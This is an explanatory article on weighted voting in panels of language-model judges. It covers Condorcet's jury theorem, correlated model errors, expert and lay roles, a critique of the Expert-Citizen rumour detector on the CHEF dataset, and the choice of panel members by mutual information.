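# Weighted voting between expert and lay judgements in language-model panels

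## What a weighted panel is and when voting can help

People now often use language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, as judges that check facts, review code and grade the output of other models. Any single model makes mistakes, so developers sometimes put the same case to several models, or to models and people together, and combine the verdicts by a vote. In a weighted vote, some judges' verdicts count for more than others', usually because someone considers those judges experts and the rest laypeople. Developers hope the group will be right more often than its best judge alone, but if the judges all make the same mistakes, the vote will repeat them.

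Suppose a newspaper wants to check the claim that a city's tap water contains more lead than the law allows. One strong model and three smaller, weaker ones read the same documents. The strong model answers "false" and the others answer "true". The four models form a *panel*, and each is a *member*. Under *majority vote*, every member counts once and the answer with the most votes wins, so the panel's verdict is "true", by three to one. An *aggregation weight* is a number that multiplies a member's vote before the votes are added up. With a weight of 4 for the strong model and 1 for each of the others, "false" wins by four to three.

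Weights often start out as raw scores on no particular scale. The usual way to tidy them up is *softmax*, a function that turns a list of scores into positive numbers that sum to one. For scores $s_1, \ldots, s_n$, the weight of member $i$ is

$$w_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{e^{s_1} + \cdots + e^{s_n}}$$

If the strong model has a score of 2 and three weaker models each have 0.5, then $e^2$ is about 7.39 and $e^{0.5}$ about 1.65. The four exponentials add up to 12.33, so the strong model's weight is 0.60 and each weaker model's is 0.13. The weaker models can never outvote the strong model because it holds more than half of the total weight, so there is no point in consulting them. If the strong model's score is 1.5 instead, its weight falls to 0.48, against 0.17 for each weaker model, and the three can overrule it, but only if they all agree. Softmax weights depend only on the differences between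 scores. With three equally scored weaker models, the strong model holds a majority of the weight when its score is more than about 1.1 (the natural logarithm of 3) above theirs.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

Whether the weaker models should ever be able to overrule the strong one depends on how often each is right and on whether they go wrong together. The classic treatment is a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher, published in 1785. *Bridging Dependence* (2026) lists its conditions. There are exactly two options, and every member votes for one of them. All members have the same chance of being right, that chance is above one half, and they judge independently. If $p$ is the chance that one member is right and the number of members $n$ is odd, the chance that the majority is right is

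$$P = \sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{k} p^k (1-p)^{n-k}$$

If three members are each right 70% of the time, all three are right with probability 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.343, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.441. The majority is therefore right 78.4% of the time. With nine such members, the figure is 90.1%, and it approaches 100% as the panel grows. Panels of weaker members must be much larger. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Jury Theorems*, a panel needs 17 members to pass 80% if each is right 60% of the time, 71 members at 55%, and 1,771 at 51%.

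Adding two members to an odd-sized panel can change the verdict only if the existing vote had a margin of one. In that case, all the other votes cancel out and the remaining vote decides. The new members correct a wrong verdict if that deciding vote was wrong and both of them are right, which has probability $(1-p)p^2$. They overturn a right verdict with probability $p(1-p)^2$. A correction is more likely than a new error exactly when $p$ is above one half, which is why a larger panel helps in that case.

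Majority voting lowers accuracy when members choosing between two answers are right less than half the time. If each is independently right 30% of the time, the majority is right 21.6% of the time with three members and 9.9% with nine. A model with a good overall record can easily fall below chance on some kinds of question, such as trick questions or those involving widespread misconceptions, and adding members then makes the panel worse. The threshold is lower when there are more than two possible answers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* describes an extension in which members need only pick the correct answer more often than any single wrong one.

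The members of an expert-and-lay panel are, by design, not equally accurate. Suppose the strong model in the lead example is right 90% of the time and each weaker model 60%, all independently. Even if the strong model decides every two-two tie, the panel is right only 86.4% of the time, so the newspaper would do better to ask the strong model alone. If the weaker models are right 70% of the time, the same rule gives 91.0%, a small gain over the strong model. The difference comes from the cases where all three weaker models contradict the strong one. At 60% accuracy, the strong model is still right in about 73% of those cases. At 70%, the weaker models are right in about 58% of them and should overrule it. Good weights let the weaker models overrule the strong one only when they are more likely to be right, and one can calculate these weights if one knows each member's accuracy.

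### Conditional independence

All of this arithmetic assumes *conditional independence*, which means that once you know the correct answer, learning that one member got the case wrong tells you nothing about whether another did. This is the condition language models are most likely to violate. Two good judges can meet it and still agree most of the time because both tend to be right, and that kind of agreement does no harm.

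Keeping the members apart does not make their errors independent. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, jurors who never speak to each other can still err together because they heard the same misleading witness or learned to reason in the same way. Suppose five cases in six are straightforward and each member gets 80% of them right, while the rest are misleading and each member gets only 20% of those right. Each member is still right 70% of the time overall. But if one member is wrong, the case is more likely to be a misleading one, so the chance that a second member is also wrong rises from 30% to about 47%. Three members then reach 76.4% accuracy, compared with 78.4% if their errors were independent, and nine reach 82.0% instead of 90.1%. Adding more members cannot take the panel past 83.3%, the share of straightforward cases. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting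 thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a statistical model calibrated on the votes of 28 language models: if errors occur together, even a very large committee keeps making some of them.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) suggests three reasons why language models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google might share errors: they learn from much the same public internet text, go through similar training on human feedback, and share a basic architecture. These causes are conjectures, but the shared errors are well documented. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, compared with a third if they had picked among the wrong options at random. More accurate models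 shared more of their errors, even across companies, which is a problem for panels made up of several strong experts.

Voting helps less when panel members share errors, but it can still help. *Measuring Public Participation in Local Government* (2026) combined three classifiers that sort speakers in city council meetings. All three used the same underlying model and differed only in the examples and context they received, so they were not independent. Their individual accuracies were 84.7%, 85.2% and 86.7%, and their majority vote reached 87.7%, one point above the best classifier. Three independent classifiers with those accuracies would have reached about 94%, a gain of seven or eight points.

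### Four meanings of "expert" and "lay"

The theorem describes panel members only by their chance of being right and has no separate category for experts. Writing about panels uses "expert" and "lay" in at least four different senses, and evidence about one sense transfers poorly to the others.

Sometimes the "expert" and "lay" labels refer to parts of a single trained network. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *The Future of Combating Rumors?*, built a rumour detector in which a router passes each text to a few "expert" sub-networks while a parallel set of "citizen" sub-networks produces slightly different readings of it. A final step adds the two sides with separate weights. The labels describe the design and are not evidence that the expert parts are more accurate.

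In other panels, the expert and lay judges are the same model given different role prompts, such as one to answer as a cardiologist and one to answer as an ordinary patient. Tillmann (2025), in *Literature Review Of Multi-Agent Debate For Problem-Solving*, cites a multi-agent system whose performance dropped most when its designers removed the role descriptions, so roles can be useful. But *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (2026) reports that expert roles make answers less accurate. The two results are compatible if a role helps to divide up a task or set a tone without adding any knowledge. In any case, a job title in a prompt is a poor reason to give a vote more weight.

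A third usage applies "expert" and "lay" to different models of unequal accuracy, as in the tap-water example. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2025) tested four-model panels that mixed strong and weak variants. In one set of results, majority vote was right 89.3% of the time when all four members were strong and 82.6% when two were weak. In this usage, a model can be called "expert" based on its measured accuracy, which is what the theorem's $p$ stands for.

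Finally, the experts may be people with professional training and the lay members people without it. *Tournesol* (2021), which describes a project to collect human judgements of online content, proposes giving experts more voting rights within their own field on subjects such as vaccination and climate change. That seems sensible where misconceptions are common, but training is only a proxy for accuracy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns that any such proxy may mislead, because people without a university education might judge a given question as well as graduates, and excluding them could make the group less accurate.

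### Three yardsticks

Researchers judge whether a panel "works" by comparing its accuracy with different standards. The most lenient is the *average member*, the accuracy expected from picking a member at random. The *best single judge* is harder to beat. The third standard is the share of cases in which *at least one member is right*. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) explains that no vote, weighted or not, can exceed this share, because when every member is wrong there is no correct answer to choose.

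In the earlier panel of one 90% model and three independent 60% models, the average member is right 67.5% of the time, the best member is right 90% of the time, and at least one member is right in 99.4% of cases. The vote is right 86.4% of the time, which is nearly 19 points better than the average member but almost 4 points worse than the best.

Real panels show the same spread. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and took the majority label of 100 human annotators as the correct answer. The vote scored 72.0%, clearly above the models' average of about 67.5% but almost the same as the best model's 71.8%. At least one model was right on 94.9% of the items, so the vote was far below the score possible by picking a correct model each time. On a second dataset of the same kind,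 the best model beat the vote by 6.5 points. *Wavering Oracles* (2026) reports a similar shortfall for seven models. Picking the most common answer scored only about 88.6%, although the best model scored 95.3% and at least one was right 99.8% of the time.

The largest count is in *Are Diversity Metrics Measuring Diversity?* (Kim, 2026), which covers every possible three-model panel from pools of 20 to 30 models. In every panel, at least one member was right on some question that the best member got wrong, so there was always room to improve on the best member. An unweighted majority beat the best member in 9.95% of panels on a broad knowledge test, 4.68% on a test of common misconceptions and 0.61% on questions that require combining several documents. These rates slightly understate how well voting would do in practice, because Kim identified the best member on the same questions used for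 the comparison, while a real user would have to pick it beforehand. When Kim chose the best member on half of the questions and compared on the other half, the rates rose to about 16%, 13% and 3%.

*Replacing Judges with Juries* (Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues, 2024) is often cited as evidence that panels beat single judges. Its panel of three small models outperformed GPT-4, then the default choice of judge, at less than a seventh of the cost. But GPT-4 was not on the panel, and it did worse than every panel member on two of the three single-step question-answering datasets. On one of the three datasets, the panel's agreement with human graders was 0.763, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, compared with 0.749 for its best member and 0.627 for GPT-4. On another, the best member beat the panel by 0.873 to 0.867. The headline comparison is with a single model outside the panel,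 although Kohli describes it as a comparison with the average judge. The two studies seem to conflict because they use different baselines. When the panel's vote is compared with its best member, they nearly agree, since the vote roughly matches that member on some datasets and loses to it on others.

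## A full example in which experts and citizens vote on rumours

Expert-Citizen Collective Wisdom, a rumour detector from March 2024 by Xu and colleagues, uses an explicit formula to weight the votes of experts and laypeople. Its parts are old by now, but it is small enough to follow from input to verdict, and the researchers tested it with each side removed in turn. The "experts" and "citizens" are parts of one neural network, rather than people or separate models, and are trained together. The names reflect the idea that experts make mistakes too, so the detector should also draw on something like public opinion.

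### One claim through the network

The test claims come from *CHEF* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2022), a Chinese dataset of 10,000 real-world claims collected from fact-checking and news websites. The possible labels are "supported", "refuted" and "not enough information". One claim is that 120,800 students sat the 2019 high school entrance exam in Chengdu but schools took only 43,000. The correct label is "refuted", because the larger number covers the whole city and the smaller one covers only its 13 central districts.

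The network first turns the claim into a vector, $S$, which is a long list of numbers meant to capture the claim's meaning. It does this with Chinese LLaMA, a version of the LLaMA language model with 20,000 extra Chinese tokens (the chunks of text that a model processes as units). The experts and citizens all work from this one vector, so they cannot recover the difference between the city and its central districts if the vector has lost it.

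A bigger problem with the Chengdu claim is that, as far as the equations show, the experts and citizens receive only its text. Without the enrolment figures, they can judge it only by its wording and by whatever the language model has already learned about the subject.

On the expert side, a *router* multiplies $S$ by a learned matrix to get one score per expert, and softmax turns the scores into weights. Each expert is a small feed-forward layer, which multiplies the vector by one matrix, replaces negative numbers with zero and multiplies by a second matrix. The expert side's output is the weighted sum

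$$H = \sum_{e} G_e \cdot \mathrm{FFN}_e(S)$$

where $G_e$ is the router's weight for expert $e$ and $\mathrm{FFN}_e$ is that expert's layer. The weights change from claim to claim, unlike the fixed weight of 4 in the tap-water example. A claim about schools should, ideally, give most of the weight to an expert that handles such subjects well.

Xu and colleagues write that the router saves computation by picking a select few experts. Plain softmax cannot pick only a few, because it gives every expert a positive weight. With ten experts, one that scores 2 points above nine others with equal scores gets a weight of 0.45, and the other nine share 0.55. Using only a few experts would take an extra step that drops the small weights, and the equations contain no such step. In the equations, the router also receives no information about a claim's subject. The paper does not show which experts handled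 which claims, so it is unclear whether the experts specialise.

On the citizen side, several small networks each map $S$ to its own vector, $P^j$ for citizen $j$. Another layer re-encodes these readings, and an *attention* step then simulates discussion among the citizens. For each citizen, the network compares that citizen's vector with everyone's, converts the similarities into weights with softmax, and takes the weighted average of the vectors. It then joins this average, $N^j$, which reflects the group's influence, to the citizen's initial reading to form $C^j$.

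This is one round of averaging, so no citizen gives a reason and nobody can point out that 43,000 refers to the central districts. Nothing in the equations makes the citizens differ either. They start from the same vector and train towards the same answers, so their differences presumably come from random starting values, and the averaging then makes them more alike. The panel is therefore very unlikely to satisfy conditional independence. The paper reports neither the accuracy of individual citizens nor how often they are wrong together.

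### The voting formula

Each side now passes through a softmax, giving $E = \mathrm{softmax}(H)$ for the experts and $D^j = \mathrm{softmax}(C^j)$ for citizen $j$. The final verdict is

$$F = \mathrm{softmax}(W_e \cdot E + W_c \cdot D^j)$$

where $W_e$ and $W_c$ are weight matrices for the experts and the citizens, which the network learns in training.

In a simple case with one citizen, each side assigns a probability to each of three labels. Suppose that on the Chengdu claim the experts give 0.80 to "refuted", 0.15 to "supported" and 0.05 to "not enough information", and the citizen gives 0.30, 0.60 and 0.10. If each matrix multiplies its side's probabilities by a single number, the verdict depends on those two multipliers.

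| Weight on experts | Weight on citizen | Refuted | Supported | Not enough information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.48 | 0.34 | 0.18 |
| 5 | 5 | 0.85 | 0.15 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 5 | 0.43 | 0.53 | 0.04 |

Going from 1 and 1 to 5 and 5 leaves the balance between the two sides alone, and yet the probability of "refuted" rises from 0.48 to 0.85. The reason is that the last softmax receives numbers that are already probabilities. With weights of 1 (identity matrices), the best any label can do is a total of 2, when both sides are completely certain of it and the other labels get 0. The final probability is then

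$$\frac{e^2}{e^2 + 1 + 1} = \frac{7.39}{9.39} \approx 0.787$$

so even unanimous certainty comes out as less than 79% confidence. To reach 99%, the two weights must add up to about 5.3. Simply averaging the two sides' probabilities would have no such ceiling. Here, the learned matrices have to set the scale of the confidence as well as the relative influence of experts and citizens.

With three labels, a full matrix has nine entries, so it can move support between labels as well as scale it. If the experts tend to answer "not enough information" on claims that turn out to be false, training can set $W_e$ to count that answer towards "refuted". This may well improve accuracy, but it means that no single number measures the weight of an expert's vote. Comparing the two matrices entry by entry would not measure it either. Because each side's probabilities sum to one, you can add a constant to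 a whole row of $W_e$, subtract it from the same row of $W_c$, and get exactly the same verdicts. Xu and colleagues also do not print the matrices, so we cannot tell whether the experts counted for more than the citizens.

Anyone rebuilding the network will also have to fill two gaps in the formula. One is how to combine the judgements of several citizens. The right-hand side has an index $j$ for the citizen, but the left-hand side does not, and the formula doesn't sum or average over $j$. With identity matrices, summing over ten citizens would give them ten times the weight of the experts' single combined verdict, while averaging would give the two sides equal weight. Training could compensate by shrinking $W_c$, so the choice may matter little for accuracy.

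The other gap is in the definition of $D^j$. The citizen's softmax is applied to $C^j$, the concatenation of two vectors, which does not clearly give one probability per label. If each vector had three entries, $D^j$ would contain six probabilities. The equations may leave out a further layer. The table above therefore shows the vote as its designers seem to have intended it.

After the network reaches a verdict, the system looks up the most similar passage in a database of debunking texts. It then gives GPT-4 the claim, the verdict and the passage, and instructs it to explain the verdict. This is the first step that uses evidence. GPT-4 is not an independent member of the panel, because it receives the verdict before it writes anything.

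### Results on CHEF

Xu and colleagues trained the network on 80% of the claims and tested it on the remaining 2,000. They compared it with seven pre-trained language models, each with a simple classifier on top, and with versions of their own network that had parts missing. The last column converts each gap into a number of test claims.

| System | Accuracy | Claims behind the full network |
|---|---|---|
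| Full network | 89.30% | – |
| Without weighted voting | 88.16% | about 23 |
| Without citizens or vote | 87.80% | 30 |
| Without experts or vote | 87.02% | about 46 |
| LLaMA 2 with a classifier | 85.05% | 85 |
| BERT with a classifier | 74.15% | 303 |

The lead of 4.25 points over LLaMA 2, the best of the seven, is about four times its standard error (the typical error from testing on a limited sample), which is too large to attribute to a lucky choice of test claims. Most of this lead comes from the expert side, which beats LLaMA 2 by 2.75 points on its own. The citizens and the vote together add the other 1.50 points. A plain vote improves on the expert side by only 0.36 points, or about seven claims.

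Several of the other baselines are too weak to be very useful comparisons. On claims about culture, BART, RoBERTa and DeBERTa have identical scores, which match those of a model that gives every claim the same label. About half of the claims in CHEF are "refuted", so always answering "refuted" would be right about half the time, and DeBERTa scored only 55.55% overall. The paper also gives no accuracy for GPT-4 judging the claims by itself, although GPT-4 was the strongest model in the system and the natural choice for the best single judge.

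The case for weighted voting rests on a 1.14-point gain in accuracy, from 88.16% to 89.30%. With 2,000 test claims, each accuracy has a standard error of about 0.7 points. If the two errors were unrelated, the difference would have a standard error of about 1 point, nearly as large as the gain. The true uncertainty may be smaller because both versions answered the same claims, but establishing that would take a paired test, and the paper reports none.

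Retraining the same network from a different random start also changes its accuracy. Hu and colleagues trained each model in their own CHEF experiments five times, and the results had standard deviations of 0.8 to 2.9 points. They used different models and a smaller test set, so the rumour network may vary less. Still, retraining alone might easily produce a gain of 1.14 points, and Xu and colleagues do not mention repeated runs.

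They do not mention a validation set either, which is a separate set of claims for choosing the settings. They tried different numbers of experts and citizens, and accuracy ranged from 86.81% to 88.89% with six experts and reached 89.30% at best with ten. If they chose ten experts by looking at the test claims, 89.30% is the best of several attempts and is probably slightly too high. The worst and best settings differ by about 2.5 points, more than twice the gain from weighting.

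The figures for citizens are hard to reconcile. With ten experts, accuracy rises from 87.95% with two citizens to 88.68% with ten, which the paper describes as consistent improvement. Yet the full network, also with ten experts, scored 89.30%. Unless the full network had more than ten citizens, either accuracy peaked between two and ten citizens or the figures come from different runs.

With 2,000 claims, each claim is worth 0.05 percentage points, so every accuracy from a single run should be a multiple of 0.05. This is true of the full network and all seven baselines, but not of 88.16% and 87.02%. Those two figures could be averages over several runs or come from a different set of claims. In either case, this also suggests that the comparison with the full network may not be like for like.

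Even if the gain were solid, its cause would be unclear, because the paper does not explain what replaced the weighted vote. If it was a plain sum of the two sides, the comparison version was also limited by the 0.787 ceiling, and the learned matrices may have helped by correcting the scale. A fairer comparison version would multiply both sides by the same learned number, so that the two versions differed only in the balance between experts and citizens.

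Weighted voting looks far more valuable when measured by F1, a score that combines precision (the share of claims given a label that deserve it) with recall (the share of claims deserving a label that receive it). The full network has an F1 of 89.19%, against 82.68% without weighted voting, a gap of 6.5 points. However, with three labels, the scores can be averaged in more than one way. If each label counts in proportion to how common it is, average recall always equals accuracy, because both are the number of correct answers divided by the number of claims, but the two usually differ if all labels count equally.

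For the full network, recall and accuracy are both 89.30%. Without weighted voting, recall is 81.35% and accuracy is 88.16%. The two rows almost certainly use different averages, and the one that weights all labels equally gives a lower score to a model that does poorly on rare labels. Only about one in seven claims in CHEF is labelled "not enough information", so much of the 6.5-point gap could come from the change of formula. The 5.3-point lead in F1 over LLaMA 2 does not have this problem, because LLaMA 2's recall also equals its accuracy.

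**Results by subject.** Leaving aside a small category called "life", the network's lead over LLaMA 2 ranges from 2.05 points on society to 6.61 on culture. Its lead on science is 5.27 points, but the published scores fit a test set of 95 claims, which would make that a difference of five claims. In the "life" category, the network scored 100% where some other models failed, and Xu and colleagues take this as a sign that collective wisdom helps when data are scarce. But every model scored either 100% or 50% in that category, as one would expect if there were only about two test claims. BART, which was right on 56.70% of claims overall, also scored 100%.

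CHEF is officially divided into 8,002 training claims, 999 for development and 999 for testing, with equal numbers of each label in the test set. Xu and colleagues evidently made their own split, with twice as many test claims and unbalanced labels. A model can score higher on an unbalanced test set just by favouring the common label, so 89.30% is not comparable with results on the official one. Hu and colleagues had also put claims that appeared on more than one website into the training set, to keep them from also appearing in the test set. A new split may have undone this precaution.

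In the original CHEF experiments, a classifier based on BERT scored 54.5% on the official test set when it saw only the claim and 79.0% when it also saw evidence that human annotators had selected. A single judge thus gained more than 24 points from reading the relevant sentences. For a claim like the one about Chengdu, showing the judge the enrolment figures seems much more promising than adding citizens who have not seen them either.

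### Related systems

Nobody appears to have published a replication of the Expert-Citizen network. *Large Language Models and Social Media Information Integrity* (Xiong, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), which analysed 215 papers, cites the network in passing as an example of language models detecting inconsistencies. Other systems use parts of its design, but usually only the expert side or only the citizen side.

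The expert side of the design is older than the citizen side. *MDFEND* (2022) had already used a gate to combine several expert sub-networks for fake news in different subject areas. Xu and colleagues did not include it as a baseline, though it was an obvious choice. In *Toward Effective Multi-Domain Rumor Detection in Social Networks* (2026), Sheikhqoraei, Heshmati and colleagues built a similar detector for Persian posts on X. Its gate receives the subject of each post along with the text, which gives it some basis for sending a health rumour to a health expert. They also set aside a validation set and averaged ten runs. Their network reached 79.98% accuracy, compared with 78.18% for the *MDFEND* design.

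They then ran a test that the Chinese data did not get, in which they removed all 449 posts about one murder case from training and used them as the test set. Accuracy fell to 69.63% for their network and 69.61% for its rival. Both lost around ten points or slightly less, and the accuracy gap between them almost disappeared, though a lead of 2.7 points in F1 remained. A detector mostly has to deal with new rumours, and a small gain on familiar events may not carry over to them.

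Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Collaboration and Controversy Among Experts*, simulated public reaction to new rumours, which have few comments. Their system uses expert sub-networks inside a language model to write additional comments, sorts the real and artificial comments into two groups by their stance towards the post, and passes the differences between the groups to a classifier. This improved five existing detectors on four datasets. Because the system uses disagreement as information about the post and does not add up votes, it offers no evidence on how to weight experts against laypeople.

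Researchers still use CHEF, but not in a way that helps to check the 89.30% figure. *RoE-FND* (2025), which has language models learn from their own earlier analyses of news items, splits the dataset into sets of 5,754, 666 and 666 claims and classifies claims only as true or false.

Other researchers have replaced sub-networks with separate language-model agents. In the *Agentic Multi-Persona Framework for Evidence-Aware Fake News Detection* (2025), agents in the roles of journalist, legal analyst and scientific expert work under a supervisor, share a memory and receive retrieved evidence along with the claim. *Assessing the Potential of Generative Agents in Crowdsourced Fact-Checking* (2025) builds a lay crowd of agents with the profiles of varied, realistic users. Here too the roles come from prompts, but each agent gives its own answer, which can be checked against known answers to find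 out whether the "scientific expert" is more accurate than the crowd. The citizens in the rumour network were trained only as parts of a whole, so their separate outputs may not be sensible verdicts.

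## Choosing the members and deciding who counts as an expert

A designer can test each member of a panel before giving it a vote if the members are separate judges, unlike the experts and citizens of the rumour network. The test shows whether an "expert" is actually more accurate, regardless of whether the label comes from a role prompt, a stronger model or professional training.

### Role prompts

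The easiest way to make an expert is to tell a model that it is one. *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* directly tests whether this makes the model's answers more accurate. The researchers wrote 12 role descriptions, eight for experts in areas such as maths, coding and the humanities, and four for types of behaviour, such as a critic or a safety monitor. They tried these descriptions on five small models using MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, and MT-Bench, a set of open-ended tasks that another model marks from 1 to 10.

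| Model | Exam, no role | Exam, matching expert role | Exam, average of all 12 roles | Open-ended, no role | Open-ended, matching expert role |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.7% | 69.0% | 66.9% | 7.56 | 7.53 |
| Mistral-7B | 59.8% | 58.4% | 58.4% | 8.74 | 7.16 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 68.4% | 46.3% | 49.1% | 7.23 | 7.46 |
| R1-Llama-8B | 53.1% | 50.5% | 49.5% | 6.51 | 6.73 |
| R1-Qwen-7B | 52.6% | 34.4% | 35.1% | 6.78 | 6.73 |

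The expert role lowered exam accuracy in all five models, by between 1.4 and 22.1 points. Compared with the average across a mixture of mostly irrelevant roles, the matching expert role did better in two models, worse in two and the same in one, and the gap was never more than 2.8 points. Giving extra weight to the panel member with the most suitable job title would therefore have gained little or nothing.

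Llama's score on social science fell from 77.3% to 21.8%, which is below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. The role may have made the model answer in a form that the scoring program could not read, rather than reducing its knowledge. That would still be a problem for a panel's designer, because unreadable answers cannot be counted as votes.

On the open-ended tasks, the results depended on the model and the type of task. An expert role raised Llama's score from 5.55 to 7.20 for extracting information from a text but lowered it from 8.30 to 7.15 for coding. Qwen2.5 improved in five of the eight categories, while Mistral got worse in all eight. One task was to find the probability that two dice add up to at least 3. Without a role, Mistral correctly identified a double one as the only outcome below 3, which gives 35/36. In the role of a maths expert, it counted nine such outcomes.

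These models are small, and open-ended answers have qualities other than correctness. In *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?*, Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o mini 1,140 open-ended questions covering 38 expert roles in medicine, psychology, finance, law, science and technology. They compared using no role, a generic expert role and two methods of picking the best role from a library. They had Claude Haiku 4.5 score each answer out of five without showing it which method had been used.

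With the better of the two picking methods, the score for depth of expertise rose from 3.64 to 3.92, while clarity fell from 4.90 to 4.55. Accuracy barely changed, from 4.05 to 4.01. Roles helped a little on requests for advice, especially in medicine and psychology, but hurt on requests for an explanation. A panel member usually has to decide whether something is true, so extra depth helps little unless it changes the verdict.

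Ji, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested the most up-to-date models in *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution*. They took real conversations in which users had assigned the model a role, and wrote a second version of each request without it. Eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, answered both versions. The role made the models worse at following explicit instructions, such as a word limit or a required format. Compliance fell by 17 to 30 points, depending on the model. This is a serious drawback in a judge that has to return its verdict in a fixed form.

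Ji and colleagues also found an apparent benefit. Marks for correct domain knowledge rose in seven of the eight models, by up to 9 points, but fell by nearly 5 in Claude Sonnet 4.6. The marking method may explain why these results seem to contradict the exam results. A language model marked the answers against a checklist of points that a good answer should contain, and expert roles tend to produce fuller answers, which cover more of those points. The exam compares each answer with a known correct one, which is much closer to what a panel member has to do.

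A role might still be useful if it made a model get different cases wrong than the same model does in another role. Averages like these can't show whether that happens, because two roles with the same accuracy could share all of their errors or very few. Members that differ only in their roles should have equal votes until a test on questions with known answers gives a reason to weight them differently.

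### A simulated court with lay judges

In *Agents on the Bench*, Jiang and Yang (2024) use role prompts to simulate Chinese courts in which professional and lay judges decide cases together. All the judges in their system, AgentsBench, run on the same language model. According to the journal version, *AgentsBench* (2025), the prompts tell professional judges to follow legal rules, principles and landmark cases. Lay judges are given a profession, an age and a personality, and are told to focus on ethics and society. Professional judges also store patterns of legal reasoning from earlier cases, while lay judges store common-sense observations.

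A professional judge always presides, and the system picks the lay judges at random from a pool. Every judge first proposes a prison term independently and gives reasons. The judges then discuss the case and revise their proposals until the presiding judge decides they agree. If they still disagree after the last round, the presiding judge sets the term. The system has no aggregation weights, but the presiding judge's power to settle disagreements works much like a very large weight.

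Jiang and Yang tested the system on 500 real criminal cases. The judges received the facts, the charge and the relevant law, and predicted the sentence. The bench scored 86.33% when it ran on GPT-4, compared with 80.98% for GPT-4 answering alone. It also beat the best single prompt by about 4 points on each of two weaker models. The score measures how close the prediction is to the real sentence on a logarithmic scale. As printed, the formula gives 0 for a perfect prediction and 1 for the worst, so the published percentages are presumably one minus the formula's result.

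It is unclear whether the lay judges contributed to this improvement, because Jiang and Yang did not run the bench without them. The bench also gets several attempts at each case and a chance to revise them, while the single model gets one attempt, so three identical professional judges might have done just as well.

The papers describe only one case in full, a bribery and fraud case, and it shows no sign that the lay judge helped. The presiding judge proposed 60 months, the second professional 48 and the lay judge 54. After two rounds of discussion, all three agreed on 54. The three initial proposals also average 54, as do the two professionals' proposals alone. The real sentence was 58 months, so the presiding judge's first proposal was closer than the panel's final decision.

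The bench had its largest lead on morality. Three legal professionals read a sample of 100 outputs and judged whether each properly considered moral and social factors. With GPT-4, 76.2% of the bench's outputs passed, compared with 52.2% for the best single prompt. On legality and logic, the two were within about two points of each other. But the lay judges' prompts included an explicit request for ethical and social considerations, and as far as the papers describe them, the single prompts did not. Adding that request to a single judge's prompt would produce the same kind of reasoning with much less compute, and it should have been tested as a comparison.

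### Models of unequal accuracy

Using different models avoids the problem of one model filling every role, and their accuracy is easy to measure. Choosing only the most accurate models can produce a worse panel than including a weaker one.

Suppose a strong model gets 900 out of 1,000 yes-or-no claims right. A second model gets 800 right, and its errors include 40 of the 100 claims the strong model got wrong and 160 of the 900 it got right. The panel will decide by majority vote, and there are two candidates for the third seat. The table assumes that the second and third models' errors overlap only by chance within each of these two groups of claims.

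| | Candidate A | Candidate B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy alone | 85% | 80% |
| Right on the strong model's 100 errors | 10 | 70 |
| Wrong on the strong model's 900 correct answers | 60 | 170 |
| Errors that the vote corrects | 6 | 42 |
| Correct answers that the vote spoils | 11 | 30 |
| Accuracy of the panel | 89.5% | 91.2% |

Candidate A is more accurate than Candidate B, but it mostly repeats the strong model's mistakes, and a panel that includes it is slightly worse than the strong model alone. Candidate B makes more mistakes but is often right where the strong model is wrong. A weaker member can improve on the strong model's answer only in those cases, and in all others it can at best leave the answer unchanged.

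Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026) turned this idea into a selection method in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*. They first proved that, if the models' errors are independent, the best panel of a given size consists of the most accurate models. Choosing a less accurate model can therefore help only when models share errors.

Their method uses *mutual information*, written $I$, which measures in bits how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The first member is the model whose answers give the most information about the correct answer. At each later step, the method adds the candidate that contributes the most new information beyond what the existing members' answers already provide. If errors are equally likely whether the correct answer is yes or no, a candidate's contribution is

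$$\Delta = I(Y; X_j) - I(X_j; X_S) + I(E_j; E_S)$$

Here $Y$ is the correct answer, $X_j$ is the candidate's answer, and $X_S$ stands for the answers of the members chosen so far. $E_j$ and $E_S$ record which of these answers are wrong. The first term rewards accuracy. The second penalises a candidate whose answers one could predict from the other members' answers. The third offsets part of that penalty, since two good models will often agree just because both are right.

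For example, if two 80%-accurate models always give the same answer, the second contributes 0.278 − 1 + 0.722 = 0 bits. If their errors are independent, they are both wrong on 4% of questions, and the second contributes 0.278 − 0.096 + 0 = 0.182 bits. If they are both wrong on 12% of questions, it contributes 0.278 − 0.366 + 0.153 = 0.065 bits.

An older rule for choosing inputs to a statistical model uses only the first two terms. It would give the last of these candidates, a useful model with 80% accuracy, a score of −0.088 and a model that answered by tossing a coin a score of 0, so anyone following the rule would choose the coin-tossing model. Anyone who picks panel members simply because they disagree with each other risks the same mistake.

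Turkmen and colleagues tested the method on medical exam questions converted to yes-or-no form. They used 80% of the questions to select members from 12 models and learn how to combine their answers. The best panel had five members and an error rate of 16.3%. Picking the five most accurate models gave 17.0%, no better than the most accurate model alone, which was wrong on 16.9% of the questions in one run. The older rule chose two models with about 66% accuracy as the second and third members, and its error rate levelled off at around 17.3%.

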